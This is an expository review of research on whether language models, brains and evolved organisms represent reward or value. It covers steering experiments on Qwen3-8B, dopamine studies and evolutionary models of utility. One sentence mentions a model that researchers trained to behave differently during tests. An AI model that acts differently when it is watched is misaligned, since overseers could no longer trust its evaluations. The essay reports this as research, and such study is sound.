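Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal, an estimate of how likely a model's current approach is to succeed. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. They had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph the player writes after working out the rule, they compared Qwen's average activity after the words that satisfied the rule with its activity before them. Averaging this difference over all the conversations gave a single direction in the space of possible activity, which they call the value axis. It also separated activity before the rule was satisfied from activity afterward for 25 rules that they hadn't used to construct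 it.

The axis tracked confidence in quite different tasks. Qwen's activity was further along the axis when the model wrote that its answer to a competition mathematics problem was correct, and moved back just before the model interrupted itself with words such as "Wait". It was also further along for correct code than for code with errors.

Jiang and colleagues then steered the model by adding the direction to its activity or subtracting it. Adding it made the model backtrack less, explain its code less, and say more often that an unfinished solution would succeed. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. When they asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, adding the direction made "yes" less likely, so the direction doesn't simply make the model answer "yes" more often.

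Preference training also changed how words scored on the axis. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from lists. That word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When they told a trained copy to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, much as if they had steered it towards confidence.

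However, when an option's position on the axis was raised at the point where the option appeared in the user's message, the model did not pick that option more often. A Q-comparer, by contrast, would take the action whose entry had gone up. The axis seems to reflect how well the model's own attempt is going, and it influences whether the model persists, but this doesn't show that the model compares options by their expected return.

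"Success" here is also relative to the task the model is doing. The +1 in the guessing game was a message from a user, and the model's weights didn't change in response to it. Jiang and colleagues found higher scores for test prompts than for ordinary ones in a model that other researchers had trained to behave differently during tests. They suggest that this model may associate tests with reward, or that tests may just have clearer criteria for success. They acknowledge that the axis may include quirks of the guessing game, and they did not investigate whether it comes from learning to predict text or from later training.

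Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) offer some evidence on the last question in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze made of symbols with no obvious emotional associations, some of which earned reward and some punishment. The directions they then extracted for rewarded and punished paths were nearly opposite. In tasks unrelated to mazes, steering models towards the punishment direction made them describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. Steering towards the reward direction had the opposite effects.

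Most of this also happened when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. The same directions had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already represented "functional welfare", or how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals, and that training made use of this representation. They make no claim about whether a model feels anything. If they are right, reward in the maze taught the models to connect certain symbols with an estimate they already had, and did not create a representation of the reward signal.

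*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) makes a stronger claim based on a cruder intervention. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activity before it began to answer. The probes did about as well when reading fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer as when reading all of them. In one model, the researchers then set the most predictive 1% of neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Averaged over the four layers they tried, this lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 20%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by less than one percentage point.

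Removing the predictive neurons from one layer had little effect on the model's recall of facts, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But the same pattern would appear if the neurons were needed for any long calculation, whether or not they estimate success. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, partly because they may have selected neurons that are just very active. Steering gives better evidence because it tests a prediction about a particular change in behaviour, not just a collapse.

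### The dispute over dopamine

Neuroscientists have argued about similar questions for longer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) traces the modern debate to experiments that Schultz and colleagues published in 1997. They recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons while animals learned that a light signalled a chance to earn juice. The neurons' firing reflected the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. At first, the neurons responded to the juice. After learning, they responded to the light instead, and briefly stopped firing if the juice did not arrive. The temporal-difference error in actor-critic training behaves the same way.

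If dopamine carries a reward prediction error, some part of the brain must predict future reward. But in an actor-critic system, the critic uses this prediction to train the actor, which can choose actions without it. So the dopamine evidence does not show that animals choose by comparing expected returns.

More recent experiments on mice give conflicting evidence on whether brains estimate reward. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to make some neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, track the expected reward from particular actions. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found that a REINFORCE-type model, which adjusts behaviour directly, fitted how nine mice learned to collect a reward better than a model that learns to predict reward.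 Some effects of dopamine in that study were also better explained by dopamine setting the speed of learning than by it signalling an error.

### Do brains choose by comparing economic values?

Many neuroscientists believe that the brain gives each option an economic value, a measure of its worth on a single scale, and then picks the option with the highest value. Hayden and Niv argue that it does not normally do this. Their argument is about the worth of an item such as an orange, which corresponds to r in the equations. They distinguish this from V, the prediction of future reward, so even if they are right, the brain may still use such predictions to learn.

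They point out that people can often choose without such a scale. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents and, if these are similar, compare neighbourhoods. Choices made by rules like this can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no consistent scale allows.

Hayden and Niv also question whether recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, show that neurons there encode value. These neurons respond more strongly to better options. But in an early study of monkeys, the response to an option was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Hayden and Niv suggest that a convincing test, which they knew of nobody having tried, would check whether the values add up. Two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, in a combination new to the animal,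 should together produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.1 ml.

Their most striking behavioural evidence comes from a study by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options gave rewards more often and, separately, which of two others gave punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. This is a mistake if they were comparing expected rewards, but natural if they had learned to choose one option in each pair and avoid the other. The result doesn't rule out estimates of reward, since a person who judged each option relative to its original partner would make the same mistake.

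Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy optimisation, which adjusts a policy directly, as a minimal model of how animals learn from rewards. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such methods still need estimates of return to learn. REINFORCE strengthens an action according to the return that followed it, which is a single-sample estimate of Q. The immediate reward can replace the return only in problems like bandits, where choices don't affect later rewards. In the corridor, an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn that it should move right from cell 1.

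This is a good point about learning, and Fox and Loewenstein accept that the policy doesn't use these estimates to choose actions. They argue that a model of an animal has to include the whole learning algorithm because animals keep learning. But when a network's training has ended, we can still ask about its policy alone.

### What can recordings from neurons establish?

Several studies before 2018 reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum tracked Q for one particular action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) found two serious problems with the methods behind these figures.

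Estimates of Q change slowly as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate also tends to drift slowly, so the two often rise and fall together by chance. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, the standard method classified 42% of them as tracking Q. It also classified 23% of neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats in an unrelated experiment as tracking Q. They proposed checking whether a neuron's firing rate matches the Q estimates from its own session better than those from other sessions. In existing recordings from rats, this check reduced the proportion of apparent Q neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

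The other problem would remain even without drift. A neuron that tracks the probability of choosing left will tend to fire more when Q for left is high and less when Q for right is high. In noisy data, often only one of these relationships is statistically significant, so the neuron appears to track a single Q. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned by REINFORCE and had no estimates of Q, the standard method still found such estimates in 38% of its neurons.

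Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. Under several stricter tests, neurons that tracked Q were still more common than chance would predict in most of the rat brain regions they examined, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict a test, because their sessions had similar reward schedules and so produced similar estimates. However, most of the neurons carried mixed signals. Many also tracked the difference between the two Qs, which is closely related to the policy, or their sum, which is closer to V.

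The reply makes it likely that these brain regions carry information about Q, but a recording, like a probe, can't show how that information is used. Interventions haven't settled the question either. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias an animal's choices, but experiments that damaged or inactivated the region gave conflicting results. In rats, recordings and brief disruptions of activity suggest that the region's estimates of expected reward inform a learning process elsewhere in the brain, much as a critic trains an actor, rather than driving choices directly.

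## How do organisms achieve fitness without representing it?

Bacteria, oak trees and geese behave in ways that help them reproduce, because natural selection has favoured such behaviour for billions of years. Fitness, or expected reproductive success, is therefore to organisms roughly what reward is to a trained policy. Yet almost no organism represents fitness, and even people have had the concept for less than two centuries. Writers on AI often use this comparison to argue that a policy could also get high reward without representing it.

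### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists distinguish the proximate cause of a behaviour, which is the mechanism that produces it, from its ultimate cause, which is the reason natural selection favoured that mechanism. A person shivers because a drop in body temperature triggers a reflex. People have this reflex because ancestors who shivered were more likely to survive the cold and have children. Both explanations are true, and neither requires the person or the reflex to represent children.

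In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" and not as fitness-maximisers. Selection acted on their ancestors and left them with adaptations, inherited mechanisms that used to promote reproduction. It can't adjust an individual's behaviour to suit that individual's present situation. If Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism matched the need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting eggs increases her fitness. Some mechanisms do pursue goals, but these are proximate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, rather than fitness itself.

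Eliezer Yudkowsky brought this idea to discussions of AI in 2007, using the taste for sugar and fat as an example. That taste led our ancestors to scarce calories, and it now leads people to eat ice cream. Nate Soares observes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly give up reproductive success for other things they value.

Tooby and Cosmides also suggest that no computational system could have maximising fitness as a goal, which seems too strong. A person could set out to have as many descendants as possible, and chess programs aim to win even though they can't calculate every consequence of a move. A comment on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* offers the more modest explanation that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and a larger one would need more space and energy than a dragonfly can spare. The comment suggests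 that even humans would have done worse for most of their history by reasoning about fitness, because they would have made too many mistakes.

### How *E. coli* finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. As Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains, the cell is too small to compare concentrations reliably at its two ends before random motion turns it around. It compares them over time instead:

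1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. If the concentration rises, an enzyme attached to the receptors becomes less active within a fraction of a second.
3. The drop in activity makes the cell less likely to tumble, so it keeps swimming in the same direction.
4. Over roughly ten seconds, the enzyme's activity returns to its usual level, even if the concentration stays high.

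The slow return gives the cell a short memory. Because the activity keeps going back to the same level, it depends on how the concentration has changed recently rather than on the concentration itself. A cell swimming towards the source tumbles later than one swimming away, so on average the cells move towards the source.

The signal that matters is the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration c,

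s = d(log c)/dt.

Because of the logarithm, relative changes are what matter, so a rise from 100 to 101 is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 10.1. Suppose the concentration increases by about 2% every 0.1 mm. A cell swimming straight up this gradient at 0.02 mm per second experiences a rise of only 0.4% per second.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information cells get from such faint signals. They tracked swimming cells, and they recorded the enzyme's activity in cells stuck to glass while changing the concentration around them. Their results imply that a cell in the gradient just described acquires about 0.009 bits of information per second. To tell reliably whether the concentration was rising or falling, it would need about 1 bit per run, and a run lasts about a second. The cells nevertheless drifted up the gradient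 at nearly 0.001 mm per second. Mattingly and colleagues derived the highest drift speed such a swimmer could reach at a given information rate, and found that the cells reached about 66% of it.

*E. coli* nonetheless appears to sense concentration much less precisely than physics allows, although Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that it comes close to the limit. Molecules arrive at the receptors at random, so even a perfect detector that registered every arrival would be somewhat uncertain about the concentration. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such a detector could learn about s. In very shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity carried only about 1% as much information, even at the most favourable concentration they tested. In a steeper gradient it carried up to 10%, mainly because a perfect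 detector gains less from further increases in steepness.

A cell's maximum drift speed grows with the square root of the information rate. A cell with 10% of the available information should therefore climb about a third as fast as an ideal cell, and a cell with 1% about a tenth as fast. Endres reports that ideal cells in the group's simulations did climb a few times faster. A cell only has to judge its direction correctly slightly more often than not, because its progress adds up over many runs. Berg and Purcell had assumed that it must judge correctly on each run.

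The figures of 66% and 1% are compatible because the cell makes fairly good use of the information that reaches its enzyme, but most of the information available at its surface never reaches the enzyme.

None of these steps involves offspring. In the 2021 experiments, the attractant was a modified form of aspartate that *E. coli* can't use as food, and the cells swam towards it anyway. Cells stuck to glass also responded to changes in concentration, although they couldn't swim. Chemotaxis helps bacteria reproduce where food is unevenly distributed, but nothing in the cell tracks this benefit. The cell may not even have a single state that stands for s. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the enzyme's activity is not simply an estimate of the signal, because the information is spread over changes in activity that later parts of the pathway have to decode.

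### A rule that works and a rule that fails

Small ants called *Leptothorax albipennis* live in narrow cracks in rocks, and when something destroys their nest they need a new one large enough for the whole colony. *Embodied Heuristics* describes how a scout measures a candidate site in the dark. It walks around for up to two minutes, leaving a scent trail, and then goes away. When it returns, it walks around again and registers how often it crosses its own trail, which happens more often in a smaller site.

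The method works because of a result in geometry related to a problem posed by the mathematician Buffon in the eighteenth century. If two winding paths of lengths L₁ and L₂ cover a floor of area A evenly, the expected number of crossings is

N = 2L₁L₂/(πA).

Two paths of 50 cm should cross about 159 times on a floor of 10 cm², and about 318 times on a floor half that size. In experiments, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in a site half as large as they needed, close to the predicted factor of 2. If an ant walks about the same distance each time, it can reject sites with too many crossings without calculating their area. At most, its count represents the size of the floor, not how many young the colony will raise there.

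Ground-nesting birds have rules that fail more visibly. A greylag goose that sees an egg just outside its nest reaches over it and rolls it back with the underside of its bill. In 1938 the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that if they removed the egg partway through, the goose often kept drawing its bill back to the nest. Tinbergen also offered oystercatchers a choice between a normal-sized egg, a larger gull's egg, and a model twice as long as the gull's egg. Most of the birds chose the giant model, although they could hardly sit on it.

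Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that, coincidence aside, behaviour is adaptive only if past selection built the mechanism behind it and the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanism relies on. A preference for larger eggs may have served oystercatchers well when all the eggs they met were real. The birds' choice of a larger model egg doesn't by itself prove that they don't represent fitness, since a bird that cared about fitness might mistake the model for an exceptionally good egg. But a simple preference for size explains the choice without assuming that the bird cares about fitness.

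A story about the digger wasp *Sphex* is even better known and less reliable. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres, the wasp puts it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly without end. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer criticised cognitive scientists for continuing to repeat this. The story comes from the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also described wasps that soon stopped inspecting and dragged the cricket straight in. Even if the story were accurate, it would matter less here, because a wasp could adjust to the experimenter's interference, as the planner in the corridor adjusts to a new door, and still represent only crickets and burrows.

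### Is this a confusion of levels?

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument reply that organisms maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations, so an organism can do both. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, similarly executed instructions to search for the move that led to the best position according to its evaluation. It would be odd to deny that Deep Blue was a maximiser just because it executed instructions.

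They are right that the two descriptions are compatible. To call a mechanism an adaptation is to say where it came from, and selection could in principle produce one that estimated fitness and chose the action with the highest estimate. We therefore have to examine the mechanism to find out what, if anything, it maximises. Deep Blue assigned numbers to positions and compared them before moving, so an engineer who changed the scoring would have changed its play. The chemotaxis pathway has nothing comparable for offspring. (Deep Blue's evaluation was itself only a proxy for winning, and where it misjudged a position, the computer followed the evaluation.)

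A defender could say that the oystercatcher maximises *expected* fitness, based on expectations that suited its ancestors' surroundings. This claim is very hard to refute because its defender can explain any failure by adjusting the expectations, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could fit any reward function to the same behaviour by adjusting the planner.

Treating organisms as if they maximised fitness can still be useful. Tooby and Cosmides accept it as a heuristic, and compare it to physicists' remarks that a particle "wants to decay". A biologist who assumes that animals forage efficiently may predict quite accurately when they will leave one patch of food for another. The prediction doesn't depend on what the animals represent, so its success isn't evidence about what they represent.

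### Is fitness what selection aims at?

Sotala also challenges the comparison, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. If he is right, it is misleading to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness and that humans then turned out to want other things.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one pale and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, because those moths look pale enough. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures only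 measure how much those choices favoured one variant over the other, much as the return in REINFORCE only scales an update.

In the wild, birds do the selecting that a breeder would do. Pale peppered moths were well camouflaged in England until soot blackened their surroundings and gave dark moths the advantage, which they lost when the air became cleaner. Sotala describes this as selection for pale colouring, then dark, then pale again. The paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of his view. It argues that fitness, under each of its four common definitions, measures the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

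Sotala adds that people still mostly pursue what selection favoured. They want sex, but many also want to have children and look after them, and foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. He thinks this gives some reason to expect that an AI trained consistently towards one thing would keep pursuing it.

Commenters on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* object that the traits selection favours are not arbitrary. A breeder can decide in advance to prefer pale wings, but soot favours dark wings only because they help moths survive and reproduce. One comment describes animals that move from a cold place to a warm one. Selection first favours long fur and then short fur, but throughout it also favours "long fur in the cold, short fur in the warm", and some animals do change their coats like this. Such a rule, extended to every possible circumstance,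 would amount to maximising fitness. Selection therefore favours every trait that has the same effects under current conditions.

This seems right, and it makes much of the dispute a matter of description. It also explains why organisms end up with simpler traits. A rule that covered every circumstance would be far too complicated for a genome or a brain, and selection would favour it no more than a simple preference for large eggs until a giant egg appeared. Sotala accepts that a behaviour can persist after it stops having the consequences that selection favoured it for, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history shows trained systems will depart drastically from what their training favoured.

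### Are organisms optimal?

Biologists have rarely shown that an organism is optimal for fitness, so the fact that organisms achieve fitness without representing it does not show that an optimal policy need not represent reward. As *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* points out, selection can act only on the variants that mutation supplies, so it may miss a solution that would be obvious to an engineer. It also has to modify living organisms piece by piece while they keep functioning.

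Selection can reduce average reproductive success. If one bush grows a trunk, it gets more light and shades its neighbours. Once every bush has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit.

The optimum for *E. coli* is hard even to define, because fitness depends on more than how fast a cell climbs a gradient. Mattingly and colleagues note that the cell may also need to stay near a concentration peak after reaching it, detect many different chemicals, cope with a wide range of concentrations and save energy. Given these demands, a cell that ignores 99% of the available information might still be close to optimal, but nobody has shown that it is.

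Oystercatchers' preference for larger eggs could have been optimal wherever all the eggs were real, just as "move right" is optimal until someone moves the reward, so the giant eggs don't show that the birds are suboptimal in the relevant sense either. The organisms are better evidence about what selection tends to produce than about optimality. They show that selection can produce effective behaviour through mechanisms that track concentrations, trail crossings or the size of an egg. To show that a provably optimal policy can represent no reward, we still need cases like the card with four arrows.

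## When does natural selection favour an internal utility function, and for what?

*E. coli* can find food with one rule about when to tumble. People and many other animals have to choose between options that their ancestors never faced. Economists describe such choices with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. Several economists have modelled when natural selection would favour an organism with such a function. They also ask why people seem to care about food and sex for their own sake, and not only as ways to have offspring.

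### Choosing between new gambles

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, analyses a bandit with two unfamiliar arms. Suppose each pull gives some food, and the amount of food determines the rate of offspring. The link between food and offspring has been stable for generations, but the arms are new, so no inherited habit could favour the better one.

With a very large number of pulls, a simple rule maximises expected offspring if the individual's utility for each amount of food equals the rate of offspring it leads to. Vromen describes this rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The individual first alternates between the arms and keeps a running total of how far one is ahead of the other in utility. Once the lead passes a fixed threshold, the individual stays with the leading arm for good. It needs no beliefs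 about probabilities to follow this rule.

For example, suppose that 0, 4 and 9 units of food produce offspring at rates of 0, 2 and 3. One arm always gives 4 units, and the other gives 0 or 9 with equal probability. The second arm gives more food on average (4.5 units instead of 4) but fewer offspring (1.5 instead of 2). An individual that added up food would settle on the second arm and leave fewer offspring than one that added up utility and settled on the first.

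Robson also proves a converse. If a rule is optimal for every possible pair of arms, exactly this utility function must be implicit in its choices. For example, if the second arm gives 9 units with probability α and otherwise nothing, an optimal rule must settle on that arm when α is above two thirds and on the steady arm when α is below. By varying α, an observer can discover that 4 units are worth two thirds as much as 9, much as Amin and Singh used gambles to measure the reward in each cell.

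This rules out many simple strategies, including win-stay, lose-shift. But it doesn't show that anything inside the individual stands for utility, because an enormous inherited lookup table could produce the same pulls. Vromen similarly objects that entirely hard-wired behaviour can satisfy the same consistency conditions.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call utility "representational" if it only describes choices, and "substantive" if it exists as measurable brain activity that drives them. The converse theorem establishes only representational utility. Robson and Robalino believe that human utility is substantive, but their evidence comes from neuroscience, and Hayden and Niv would dispute it.

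### Why not count offspring?

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that nobody has enough offspring to learn well which option is better by comparing offspring instead of food. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An individual that tries each option once and then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, commits to B a third of the time. After committing, such individuals average 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for those born preferring A. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that fitness is also a poor guide to decisions because it unfolds over more than a lifetime.

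In this example, however, an inherited habit of choosing A would do just as well as an inherited preference for it. A preference has an advantage only if some facts are stable enough for selection to act on while others change too quickly. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with an animal that must decide which foods to look for and where. Selection could fix both decisions if the best places never changed, but when they keep changing, the animal does better with inherited utilities for the foods and its own knowledge of where to find them.

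### Tastes that make up for mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, offer a different reason for liking food for its own sake. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success (surviving to reproduce, say) with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The individual gets a signal about each probability and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Success gives it a utility of 1, and the act of accepting gives it a utility of y whether or not it succeeds. It therefore accepts if

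y + δ > 0.

If y is 0, the individual cares only about success. The best y satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0,

which says that when the individual is undecided, accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average. If accepting were better in those cases, a slightly higher y would tip them the right way.

So y = 0 is best exactly when the individual's estimates are right, on average, in the cases where it sees no difference between the options. An individual that processes its information flawlessly meets this condition, but one that makes mistakes can meet it only if the mistakes happen to cancel out in those cases. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an arbitrarily small change in circumstances can stop them from cancelling out.

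In one of their examples, q is always 1/3 and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The individual sees p exactly, but its signal about q is noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it treats the signal as the true value of q. Suppose p is 0.4 and the signal is 0.6. Then δ is −0.2, so an individual with y = 0 rejects the option, although accepting is better.

To find the best y, suppose the individual thinks accepting is better by t. Then p exceeds the noise by t, so p is equally likely to be anywhere from t to 1, with an average of (1 + t)/2. Subtracting 1/3 gives an average true difference of 1/6 + t/2. The same formula holds when t is negative, and it equals zero when t is −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. The table shows how often each kind of individual succeeds.

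| Individual | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success (y = 0) | 0.5 |
| Always accepts | 0.5 |
| Has the best taste for accepting (y = 1/3) | 0.525 |
| Knows that q is 1/3 and cares only about success | 0.556 |

The taste makes up for less than half of the loss, and a correct belief about q would be better. Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation of intermediate tastes depends on the assumption that selection can't supply a correct belief for every situation. They argue that a mutation can easily make carrots taste slightly better, but that building knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects into a brain is vastly harder.

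On this account, a taste reflects the mistakes an individual would make without it rather than the importance of the activity. An animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. Where an individual's judgement is almost worthless, the best taste overrides it, which may be why people can't hold off blinking for more than a few seconds.

Tastes can even depend on things that have no effect on fitness. Suppose people judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well, but are bad at judging whether to eat a steak in front of them. A strong liking for steak would make them eat it, but also make them hunt on dangerous days. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a moderate liking for steak works better if it comes with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten.

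### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask what the best utility function would be if selection were free to choose any. Fitness depends on the individual's action and on the state of the world. Generations of ancestors have provided some information about that state, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy. The individual observes something else, such as the strength of the prey nearby. Selection shapes utility using the inherited information, and the individual then maximises expected utility using the local evidence. There are four cases:

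| | Utility can depend on the local evidence | Utility can't depend on the local evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The individual also knows the inherited information | Fitness alone, or an automaton's utility | Fitness alone |
| The individual has only the local evidence | An automaton's utility | Fitness plus a term for the action itself |

An individual that knows everything relevant can care about fitness alone and work out which actions promote it. Rayo and Robson consider this unrealistic for humans. For instance, nobody is born knowing that children benefit when their parents have compatible immune systems, but people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other.

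The automaton's utility function assigns 1 to the best action given all the information and 0 to any other. A similar construction can make any deterministic policy optimal for some reward. The automaton doesn't need to make inferences because its utility function already specifies the best action. Rayo and Robson doubt that humans could have evolved this way, since it would require an immense list of actions for different circumstances, but they call this argument speculative.

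They consider the last case the most realistic. Suppose the ancestral evidence suggests that the ideal amount of fat is 10 units, the individual's own evidence suggests 4, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best estimate is then 8.5. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, an individual that maximised expected fitness using only its own evidence would eat 4 units. Selection can make it eat 8.5 by adding a penalty of 3(x − 10)² for eating x units. The individual then minimises (x − 4)² + 3(x − 10)², which is lowest at x = 8.5.

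The size of the penalty depends on how precise the inherited information is compared with the individual's own. Rayo and Robson mention hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore but often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave more of the decision about rivers to them. Rayo and Robson (2013), in a later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, conclude that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of an outcome's significance. They reject the common view that it is proportional to the outcome's contribution to fitness.

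An individual need not have any idea of fitness, even though fitness appears in this utility function. Rayo and Robson point out that the same function can be written in other ways. Since fitness depends only on the action and the state of the world, an individual that cared about fat, warmth and danger in the right proportions could make exactly the same choices without ever having thought about offspring.

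The automaton and the fully informed individual would make the same choices. Rayo and Robson accept this, and say that humans may have one mechanism rather than another by historical accident. Their theorem therefore shows that a utility function with intermediate goods can be optimal, but not that an optimal organism must have one.

### The best reward for a limited agent

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studies a similar problem with simulated agents that learn by Q-learning. A fitness function scores each agent's life, but the agent learns from a separate internal reward. The optimal internal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across a range of environments. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) notes that this reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because the fitness-based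 reward is always one of the candidates.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating increased its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents ate too little.

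In another experiment, the agent could eat only by opening boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself, so agents practised for 10,000 steps and could already open them when food appeared. An observer who saw only the first half might have thought that opening boxes had nothing to do with fitness.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The agent was a simulated bird that searched three corridors for worms. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm. The internal reward could also include a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position. The bonus helped agents that planned only a few steps ahead. Once an agent could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the designer's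 reward was already optimal.

The bonus helped even more when the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see a worm until it reached it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | About 1 |
| Learns from the best internal reward | 7,450 |
| Remembers which places it has already checked | 11,530 |

The best internal reward weighted the bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating. This bonus keeps the agent exploring forever, unlike reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from its designer's.

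In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call results of this kind "weak mitigation", meaning that a helpful reward function exists. Finding it is a separate problem, which Singh and colleagues solved by exhaustive search. The experiments show that an agent can explicitly represent the expected return from one reward and thereby do well by a different measure, which it doesn't represent. They don't show that an agent needs to estimate return, because the researchers chose agents that do.

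### Are there alternatives to a utility function?

Vromen objects that Robson compares only two designs, an automaton and a flexible chooser with a utility function. Animals might instead have many specialised mechanisms for tasks such as finding food, avoiding predators and detecting cheats. Each would operate only in certain conditions, so behaviour would still change with the circumstances. Psychologists who favour this view argue that such mechanisms need less computation than a general ability to compare options and make fewer mistakes on recurring problems.

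They may work badly on new problems, which are the kind Robson's model is about. Vromen accepts that the dispute is partly empirical, since it depends on how often our ancestors faced new problems rather than familiar ones. He doubts that they ever faced anything like Robson's bandit, and adds that keeping a running total takes a good memory. But Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to learn which source was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. This suggests that great tits can cope with such problems, but not whether they use a utility function to do so.

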